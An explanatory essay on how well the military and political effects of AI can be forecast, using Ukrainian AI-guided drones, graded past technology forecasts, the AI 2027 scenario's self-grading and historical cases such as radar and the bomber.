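# Can AI's effects on war and civilian life be forecast, and what does the answer mean for arms races?

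## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. Armed forces use it to steer weapons, search drone video for targets and help plan operations, and businesses use closely related software to sort photographs and trade shares. More and more policymakers believe that AI will transform war. But researchers are still in the early stages of working out how, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a paper by Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. States still have to act on forecasts. A warship takes years to build and serves for decades, so a government that orders one is relying on a forecast of what war will be like long afterwards. A government that fears a rival's AI may also start arming before anyone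 knows what that AI can do.

### Four forecasts about one drone

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small attack drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. An NPR reporter watched a test of it in a field outside Kyiv for *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flew the drone with a control stick, picked a target on a video monitor, saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on, and let go of the stick. An onboard computer steers the drone over the last 500 metres of a flight. It runs a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, in this case hours of combat footage. The target in the test was a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and the drone carried no explosive. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use armed versions.

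Anyone who had tried, some years ago, to forecast the importance of this drone would have had four questions to answer:

1. **Existence.** Will a cheap drone that can finish its own attack exist by a given date?
2. **Adoption.** Who will put it into regular use, with the training, organisation and doctrine that this requires?
3. **Effect.** What will it do in battle once opponents respond?
4. **Politics.** What will governments buy, sign or start because of it?

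A *capability forecast* predicts that a system able to do a stated thing will exist by a stated date. An *effect forecast* predicts what a capability will change in battle or politics once people use it and opponents respond. Adoption is the step between a capability and its effects, and people who argue about military technology often leave it out.

Even the existence question is harder to pose precisely than it looks. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, told the United Nations in September 2025 that fully autonomous attack drones were "only a matter of time, not much" (Michigan Public, *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race and AI war*, 2025). That prediction is nearly impossible to get wrong because it has no date. A year later he did give a date. According to Glavcom's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian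 news report, he saw a real probability that AI would begin to make battlefield decisions the following year. This leaves open which decisions would count. The computer on the Lupynis already decides how to steer. If he meant the decision to fire, RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* reported that in late 2026 a commander or operator still made that choice in most combat systems. Two honest people could therefore look at the same front line at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Zelenskyy had been right.

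Now suppose the capability forecast comes true. In late 2024 Ukraine had dozens of home-made AI systems for guiding drones, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that only a small proportion of its fleet used them. The United States offers a cleaner test, because its defence department attached a number and a date to its plans. Under a programme called Replicator, which it launched in August 2023, it set out to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, in the words of the Department of Defense (2024). A former defence official put the number fielded by then at only hundreds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). Officials who spoke to the trade publication MeriTalk also gave a figure of hundreds, with thousands more on contract, and counted this as major progress. Either way the drones existed, since units had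 received some, and the adoption forecast was still out by something like a factor of ten. The forecaster here was the buyer. (An official target is partly a way of hurrying people along, so it would be unfair to read it as a pure prediction.)

A drone can also enter service and then perform poorly. The Russian Lancet-3 had a mode for locking on to targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both had trouble with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and put their effort into fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot. At that point, scepticism about AI guidance would have seemed justified.

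Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, became disillusioned because Russian radio jamming so easily cut the link between drone and pilot. Within about a year, his scepticism looked wrong. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. By his account, short-range drones began using it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range drones, which have been striking Russian supply convoys, followed in 2026. He thinks the longer-range drones "may prove to be a decisive development". This is an effect forecast by one journalist, made a few months into the campaign, before Russia had had much time to respond.

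The answer matters because almost every weapon meets *countermeasures*, devices or tactics that reduce its effect, so forecasting that effect requires predicting what the opponent's engineers will do as well as one's own. Jamming was a countermeasure to piloted drones, and AI guidance spread in response to jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, expects active development in 2027 of drones that navigate by comparing a camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. *Flash*, a Bulgarian news item from Fakti.bg about his warning, reports his view that jamming does not affect such drones. It adds that it is not known how accurate the system is in cloud or over changed terrain, or what other means of finding and destroying the drones might work.

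Some forecasters try to get round this by keeping their effect forecasts general. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the advantage to go to whichever system has more data and understands it better (quoted in Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). That may well be true, but it doesn't help predict which side will have the advantage or how large it will be.

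Political responses are even harder to predict from what a weapon can do. In September 2026 Zelenskyy asked the United Nations to slow the development of weapons meant to kill people. Late that month, American and Russian diplomats got a provision on human control over AI in the use of lethal weapons removed from a UN draft, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cited the *Washington Post*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Ukraine's enemies let AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, then "we've lost". These people could all agree about what a drone can do, because they differ over what they fear and whom they trust. A perfect forecast of the drone would not have predicted those differences, or whether states end up in an arms race, meaning a competition in which rivals build up arms in response to each other faster than they otherwise would.

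A little arithmetic shows how quickly the uncertainty mounts. Suppose a forecaster is good, and has a probability of 0.8 of judging each step correctly given that the steps before it were correct. The probability of being right so far is then:

| Steps judged correctly | Probability |
|---|---|
| Existence | 0.80 |
| Existence and adoption | 0.64 |
| Existence, adoption and effect | 0.51 |
| All four | 0.41 |

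A forecaster who is right 80% of the time at each step gets the whole chain right about 40% of the time. Getting the whole chain right half the time would take about 84% accuracy at each step, and getting it right 80% of the time would take about 95%.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps are not independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps as given. The 0.41 is the chance of getting every step right. Someone can be wrong about the drone and still be right about the politics, by luck or because some other weapon has the same political effect. That is a reason to be careful about giving forecasters credit for correct outcomes when they got the earlier steps wrong.

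### Why people compare AI with electricity

The drone is a convenient case because it is a single object with a single job, whereas AI has many uses. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI is much closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, a submarine or a tank. He called it an enabler, something that goes into many other technologies, and sorted its military uses into three groups. AI can direct machines such as drones without human supervision. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video, whose underlying task is much like tagging holiday photographs. It can also help to run whole operations by analysing large data sets and making forecasts that guide commanders.

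Something like this is usually called a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that people use across the whole economy and whose benefits come only after many further inventions and reorganisations. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared AI to electricity and noted that electricity gave armed forces radar as well as slightly better detonators. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) still makes this kind of comparison, likening AI to the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

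A forecaster can learn a good deal from knowing when a missile will be ready, but a general-purpose technology has no single date to forecast, because each use starts its own chain of existence, adoption, effect and politics.

Adoption also matters more than invention. Horowitz's favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for battleships, because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the same device as a moving airfield, and that changed naval warfare.

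AI could narrow or widen the gap between strong and weaker armed forces, depending on who adopts it and how fast. Horowitz set out two possibilities. If the useful military software stays close to commercial software, it will spread quickly, nobody will keep a lead for long, and the gap may narrow. If the uses that matter come out of secret military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, early adopters will keep their advantage and the strong will get stronger. Someone could forecast every capability correctly and still not know which of these outcomes to expect.

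Horowitz was writing about *narrow AI*, systems that do one constrained task such as playing Go, and he was looking about two decades ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and *superintelligence* as AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Unlike electricity, an AGI could presumably work on designing its successor, so the comparison between AI and electricity fits AGI less well.

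Both definitions describe abilities, so "AGI by 2035" is a capability forecast. It is not a very precise one, since a few writers maintain that AGI has already arrived. Rendall and colleagues think it very hard to predict how either kind of AI would affect international relations, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies respond. In terms of the four steps, later steps can affect earlier ones. A government frightened by a forecast of AGI may spend heavily on building it, or try to stop it, and so change the date.

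### Two claims about conventional forces

*Conventional forces* are armed forces other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. An armed drone is a conventional weapon by this definition, but people who predict that conventional forces will matter less usually mean the forces that states already have, chiefly crewed aircraft and ships, armour, artillery and infantry. The prediction has two versions, which are less alike than their shared wording makes them seem.

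The modest claim is that cheap autonomous weapons will beat expensive crewed ones. A modern warship costs so much that a state can own only a few, and losing one is a disaster. The same state can own thousands of small drones and accept losing most of them. Cheap weapons used to miss often, which limited the advantage of having many, but cheap sensors and AI guidance are supposed to make them accurate. An interceptor missile may also cost far more than the drone it destroys, and the Congressional Research Service lists creating this imbalance for the defender among the aims of Replicator. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, predicts that such weapons will challenge the "few and exquisite systems" of today's armed forces. Horowitz and Schwartz, writing for the defence and strategy website War on the Rocks, call large numbers of cheap, accurate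 weapons *precise mass*. The claim assumes only narrow AI, and it is about relative value, meaning that a tank or a frigate would provide less military power for the money than it used to.

The strong claim is that a state with a large enough lead in AI could override all rival forces, including nuclear ones. In the usual version, one country reaches AGI first and sets it to work on AI research. Each generation of AI helps to build a better one, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and the country has superintelligence before its rivals can catch up. It then turns that into military power, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that the enemy can no longer threaten to retaliate. The result would be a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on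 all the others. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against racing for such an advantage, attribute versions of this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, among others. Politicians have used similar language with much less detail, as when Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The strong claim is also in tension with the modest one. Cheap, accurate weapons would give power to weaker states that could never afford an aircraft carrier, but a decisive advantage would leave those states at the leader's mercy even if they had drones.

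## How accurate past forecasts of military technology and AI have been

Several researchers have graded old predictions of military technology. Nearly all of that grading covers existence, the first of the four steps, and little of it covers adoption, effect or politics.

Writers on this subject often begin with famous mistakes, but these can't show how accurate forecasters usually are, because people repeat the funny mistakes and forget the dull predictions that came true. Kott (2019), for example, recalls in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that Vannevar Bush, a chief architect of American government science, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly thought in 1943 that the world might buy only five computers. A fair test grades every prediction on a list written down in advance.

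### What makes a forecast gradable

Grading a forecast requires a specific capability, a date, and a test for whether the capability has arrived. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) excluded the forecast of a "growing role of information" by 2020, which would have been hard to show false. They kept the prediction of a precision-guided mortar round by 2020, which names a device and a date, and they supplied the test themselves: someone had to have built the system and either got it through trials, put it on sale, or used it in the field, even experimentally.

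Ideally a forecast also carries a probability. Its accuracy is then usually measured with the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

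Hardly any old military forecasts came with probabilities, so graders have had to count how many came true. This method doesn't measure how confident the forecasters were, and it counts easy and hard predictions equally.

### The weapons of 2020, seen from the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many people tried to predict what war would look like in 2020. Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that made specific technical predictions for that year and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of the US Army's Army After Next project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. They excluded predictions about naval, air, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and merged duplicates, which left 81 predictions.

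They also removed qualifications from the forecasts. If a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 provided some line of research went well, they recorded a flat claim that it would be available. This puts careful forecasters at a disadvantage. O'Hanlon, who contributed the most statements, had discussed his uncertainty at length, but the grading did not account for any of it.

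Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army then judged the statements independently, each rating only those in fields they knew. Every statement got at least four ratings on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than a simple average, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

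The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) got at least half marks. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition. That is slightly generous, since only 59 statements (73%) pass the stricter cut-off in the 2018 paper, which requires more than half marks. Their highest figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to a promising direction for research. I would not call that accuracy in the ordinary sense, because scientists may still be working on a weapon that was forecast for 2020 but did not exist by then.

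Some kinds of technology were much easier to foresee than others:

| Type of forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct view | 0.50 |

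The top three rows, which concern information, average 0.87 together, and the bottom four, which concern physical effects, average 0.65. If the two groups were really equally predictable, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if half marks count as a miss. (The calculation treats the statements as independent of one another. They aren't quite, since a few authors supplied all of them.)

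The 76% describes forecasters who were willing to be specific, because Kott and Perconti picked the sources with hindsight and dropped vague statements. Those forecasters may also have known more than the rest. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, the judges worked for the same army, and the paper concludes that long-term forecasts can guide research spending. None of this shows that the grading was too generous, but it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the study.

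It bothers me more that nobody recorded how likely an informed person at the time would have thought each statement, so we can't tell how much skill the 76% reflects. Wide use of computers on the battlefield was fairly safe to predict in the late 1990s. Other statements were bold, and a few contradicted each other. O'Hanlon predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft.

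Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, a limitation they call perhaps far more profound than the others. Under their method, a forecaster who made one safe prediction and missed everything else would get a perfect score. The omission is serious for an army because it will be unprepared for weapons nobody foresaw.

The 76% score also covers only devices. Kott and Perconti decided against grading impact or adoption because nobody can observe a weapon's impact until there is a sizeable war, and armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it. They excluded their sources' many predictions about how people would fight in 2020, although they thought a lot of them were prescient. The figure therefore applies to the existence step, where it is close to the worked example's 0.8, but it doesn't support using 0.8 for the other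 steps.

In 2000 the Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020*, a more ambitious forecast for 2020 and a blueprint for keeping American military supremacy. *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, calls the document naive and shortsighted and treats it as a test of how well officers understood war. The piece has no scoring behind it, but it suggests that people could foresee most of the technology of 2020 and still get little credit for foreseeing its wars.

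### What one forecaster got wrong

O'Hanlon also graded his own forecasts. In 2000 he had rated 29 areas of military technology by how much he expected them to advance in twenty years. "Moderate" meant an improvement of a few percent to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant doing important battlefield tasks that were previously out of reach. He was arguing against a fashionable belief that a revolution in warfare was imminent, and he rated only computer hardware and computer software "revolutionary".

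In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) left 19 of the 29 ratings (66%) unchanged. He thinks his main argument held up, since most progress was evolutionary and hard problems, such as missile defence and finding submarines, remained hard. But he changed all eight of his "high" ratings. He lowered seven to moderate, including those for chemical sensors and radio-frequency weapons, and raised robotics to revolutionary.

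By his 2018 ratings, 24 of the 29 areas in his table turned out to be moderate. He doesn't make this comparison, but someone who had predicted "moderate" for all 29 would have got 83% right and beaten him comfortably. That forecast would still have been useless to a defence ministry, because it would have missed computers and robots. This makes me cautious about every percentage here. When most things change slowly, a forecaster can score well by always predicting slow change, and the few failures will be the cases that matter most.

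O'Hanlon gives two reasons why his forecast for robotics was wrong. He had looked at technologies one at a time, but robots improved because several technologies became smaller and were combined. The wars after 2001 also gave the American military urgent reasons to use armed drones. His forecast for computers themselves was right, but he did not adequately anticipate the new vulnerabilities that came with them. He thinks those vulnerabilities may be the most consequential development of the period.

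Apart from robotics, his errors at the "high" level were all too optimistic. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives several reasons why Americans expect too much of new weapons. Some are ordinary psychology, such as the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. Others are less innocent, because the armed services compete for money and programme managers overstate what a weapon will do to get it. These incentives are a reason to be wary of forecasts from people with something to sell, but they are less relevant to a novelist's forecasts.

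### The forecasts of 1967

The best-known long list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. They listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the forecasts, and the panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely.

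*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts rated each forecast as 1 ("bingo"), 2 ("okay"), 3 ("not yet"), 4 ("oops") or 5 ("what?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The experts gave good ratings to the predictions that satellites would broadcast directly to homes and that businesses everywhere would use computers. They gave some of their worst ratings to predictions of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. They agreed least about vaguely worded forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

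Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their hundred innovations was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in about 90–95% of cases. It isn't obvious what this means, and elsewhere they deny that the book is an attempt to predict. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of about 83%. If the innovations on the second list really were less likely than those on the first, each of the hundred must have had a probability above that.

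If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Someone who put 50% on every item would get a better score, 0.25. On this assumption, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. The hit rate alone would not show this, because 45% would be a good result for a hundred predictions that the forecasters had considered unlikely.

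The mix of subjects partly explains why they did so much worse than the forecasters of the 1990s. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field, including defence, were 50% correct or less. Information technologies made up nearly half of Kott and Perconti's list. But the forecasts about physical technologies on that list averaged 65% on their own, so the mix can explain only about 11 points of the 31-point gap between 76% and 45%.

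The rest probably comes from the scoring and from what people were trying to predict. Albright's panel had to grade all hundred predictions, however odd or vague, and gave no partial credit in the final count. Kott and Perconti could discard predictions that were too vague. The forecasters of the 1990s also looked less far ahead, mostly 20 to 25 years instead of 33. Weapons take so long to develop that much of what an army will have in twenty years is already in a laboratory somewhere, and O'Hanlon based his method on this. The 1967 predictions included human hibernation, on which no laboratory had made serious progress.

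A third grading shows how much the scoring rule matters. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead were successful. To count as a success in that study, an event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 about 2020 would succeed only if the event fell between 2014 and 2026. If the predicted device appeared in 2010, the forecast would fail under that rule, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because they accepted anything that existed by 2020.

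| Graders | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s, for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 29 ratings, from 2000, for 2020 | His own rating unchanged in 2018 | 66% |
| Albright | 100, from 1967, for 2000 | Average of "okay" or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Horizons of 11 years or more | Close to the predicted year, early or late | 14% |

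The first row is somewhat reassuring for planners deciding whether to prepare for a weapon at all, but the last row is more relevant to those who need to know when it will arrive.

Forecasts about information technology did better than others in both Albright's work and Kott and Perconti's, which used lists made about thirty years apart. Albright explains this by the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious. Albright's view fits the results of an earlier project for the US defence department, which checked 310 forecasts and found that quantitative methods did better than others, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

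Kott has since looked for such trends in weapons. For everything from bowmen to tanks between 1300 and 2015, he calculated how much kinetic energy the system could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. He fitted the curve to weapons that already existed, so it has no track record as a forecast yet.

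### A list of weapons for 2040

In a more recent list, from 2020, a writer with no official expertise set out the technologies likely to matter in a conventional war in about 2040, and guessed that an expert would strike out a third of them. Technologies that have already arrived can count as successes, but six years is too early for a final grade because the rest still have fourteen years to appear.

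The clearest success is the forecast of small drones that fly into their targets and explode. The list gave a price of $10,000, which the writer called conservative. Within five years Ukraine was making such drones for under $1,000, and Ukrainian officials were reporting production in the millions a year. By early 2025 the head of the defence committee in Ukraine's parliament attributed about 70% of casualties on both sides to drones. Such drones therefore became important some fifteen years before the date on the list. They became cheap and numerous well before they became autonomous, though. The list describes a thousand drones sweeping through a city together and finding their own targets, whereas most of the drones in the 70% estimate had a human pilot each.

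Several other predictions on the list have partly come true. The writer expected small unmanned submarines to ram ships, and Ukraine has used explosive speedboats in much the same way. Drone units 3D-print parts and attachments, as predicted. Self-aiming guns were already being tested in 2020, and one apparently killed an Iranian nuclear scientist a few months later. But infantry do not yet carry self-aiming rifles that make it too dangerous for an enemy to look over a wall.

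The writer also forecast a countermeasure, which is rarer and harder than forecasting the weapon. In the writer's example, an enemy might use nets against drones, and engineers would design a net-cutter overnight. Both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over their supply roads.

None of the more spectacular predictions has come true: no army has landed troops or tens of thousands of drones in an enemy city by rocket, attacked with millions of steerable balloons carrying guided bombs, or filled a country's airspace with thousands of large missile-carrying drones. The writer expected powered exoskeletons to make little difference, and so far that looks right. The boldest claim is that better command and control will matter more than everything else on the list combined, and I don't know how anyone would judge that, even in 2040.

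The writer said only that the weapons on the list would be important by 2040, not when they would first appear. If 2040 were a predicted arrival date, the small attack drone would fail Fye's rule because it came too soon. One reader replied at the time that little had changed between 2000 and 2020 and that even less would change by 2040. That was a respectable position given O'Hanlon's record, although O'Hanlon had warned in 2018 that the next two decades might be more revolutionary than the last two, partly because of AI.

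### Forecasts about AI itself

The record for AI is much shorter, but some AI forecasters have been unusually willing to give numbers. The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole, so asking whether AI 2027 was "right" is not very useful.

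AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it had forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, puts overall progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. In August, AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and raised the figure to about 70–90%.

The February grading shows what goes into such a number. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, while its market valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. One exception, which matters for arguments about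 races, was the size of the leading company's lead. They had imagined it three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

The grade depends partly on how the predictions are averaged, which the headline doesn't show. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category, which gives 58–66%. They reasonably argued that most of their uncertainty was about what AI could do with a given amount of computing.

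It is hard to grade the forecast for the length of programming task that AI can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Progress was running at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, because the graph contained an error. Both comparisons used the same AI systems, so a grader has to decide whether to treat the model or the graph as the forecast.

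The authors are marking their own work, as O'Hanlon did, but they published a mark below 1, which counts in their favour. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the run from automated programming to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Either forecast could still be badly wrong, because the grading covers only the early stages and nobody has observed the later ones.

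Outsiders also changed their minds. FutureSearch's forecasters, who studied the models behind AI 2027 beforehand, concluded that superhuman programming systems would take longer than the scenario predicted because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close" to what was happening. By the same account, the AI 2027 team moved towards longer timelines during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened theirs again in early 2026.

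Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a proven record in forecasting, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Respondents to a separate survey at the start of 2025, which AI Futures Project reports alongside its own grades, made errors in both directions. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected the combined revenue of the leading AI companies to be about half the actual figure.

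That last result makes it hard to correct AI forecasts with a simple rule such as "add two years" or "assume everyone is too cautious". The same survey respondents were too optimistic about a test of ability and much too pessimistic about how much customers would pay. A defence ministry that noticed only one of these errors would have adjusted its other forecasts in the wrong direction.

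## Why a weapon can be foreseen and its effect missed

With so few graded forecasts of what weapons would do in war, people who think effects are harder to forecast than devices rely on an argument instead. It has four premises:

1. The effect of a weapon depends on adoption, and armed forces with similar machines adopt them differently.
2. Opponents choose their countermeasures after they learn about the weapon.
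3. Armed forces keep their plans and their countermeasures secret, so outside forecasters lack much of the evidence.
4. People who believe a forecast act on it, and this changes what they build.

Secrecy and belief also interfere with forecasts of devices, since a laboratory can hide a prototype and a government that believes in a weapon may pay to develop it. The claim that effects are harder to forecast than devices therefore rests mainly on adoption and countermeasures, which mostly come after the device exists. Historical cases can show how each of these factors works, but not how often forecasts of effects fail.

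### The same machine in different hands

The Royal Navy was slow to see what aircraft carriers could do because it was so good at fighting with battleships. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, so they could more easily imagine a carrier striking on its own.

Armies also differed in how they used tanks. In 1940 the French had roughly as many tanks as the Germans, and many had thicker armour. But France had spread a large share of its tanks among its infantry, while Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios. Even someone who had forecast the tank perfectly in 1920 would not have known which armies would use it well.

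Under Horowitz's *adoption capacity theory*, whether an organisation can absorb a new technology depends on how expensive and how disruptive the technology is. The expense depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The disruption depends on how far the technology changes what the organisation thinks its main job is and whether it threatens the organisation's leaders. Expensive technologies stay with rich states. The strongest armed forces may fail to adopt a disruptive technology because they have the most to disrupt, which is one way the balance of power can shift.

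Disruption can be a problem even when everyone knows the best way to use a machine. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, Horowitz judged that the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent at it after two decades of work.

The theory also applies to AI. Project Maven, the American programme for analysing drone video, should be fairly easy to adopt because it threatens nobody important. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, might have threatened pilots, and the American military declined to fund its production. A forecaster who knows which officers stand to lose status can therefore predict adoption better than one who knows only the machine. Horowitz admits that explanations of this kind have a weakness when they appeal to an organisation's culture, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation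 can adopt a technology until it has tried.

### The bomber and the radar

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who was then a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a town's defenders would have to search between ten and hundreds of cubic miles of air. If cloud and fog filled that space, no realistic number of fighters would find the occasional bomber. He added that no expert in Europe would say otherwise.

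This was a good argument in 1932. The newest bombers could outperform the fighters that had to catch them, and defenders who relied on their eyes and ears got only a few minutes' warning. Both facts changed within about six years. The construction methods that had improved bombers were applied to fighters too, which a careful forecaster might have expected. Radar was harder to foresee, although Heinrich Hertz had discovered in 1888 that solid objects reflect radio waves. By 1938 Britain was bringing into service a chain of coastal radar stations that could detect aircraft about 100 miles away. Bombers flying at 200 miles an hour take half an hour to cover that distance, so fighters had time to climb and could be directed to the bombers instead of searching the cloud for them.

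Germany lost so many aircraft to this system in the summer of 1940 that it turned to less accurate bombing at night. Baldwin's sentence was still literally true, because most bombers on most raids did get through. The Royal Air Force's Bomber Command lost 8,325 aircraft in 364,514 sorties over the whole war, a loss rate of about 2.3%.

The trouble is that a bombing campaign requires the same crews to go back again and again. If *q* is the share of aircraft lost on each mission, the chance of surviving *n* missions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

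| Loss per mission | Where it occurred | Chance of surviving 4 missions | Chance of surviving 30 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Bomber Command, whole war | 91% | 50% |
| 5.1% | Bomber Command over Germany, winter of 1943–44 | 81% | 21% |
| 16% | American raid on Schweinfurt and Regensburg, August 1943 | 50% | under 1% |

At the rate in the bottom row, five out of six bombers return from each raid, and about half the force is lost after four raids. A second raid on Schweinfurt in October cost the Americans about 26% of their bombers. They then stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany by day, and resumed deep daylight raids in February 1944, by which time they had fighters that could escort the bombers most or all of the way. Baldwin had correctly forecast the outcome of a single raid, but the outcome of the air war depended on the loss rate, which rose and fell as each side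 responded to the other.

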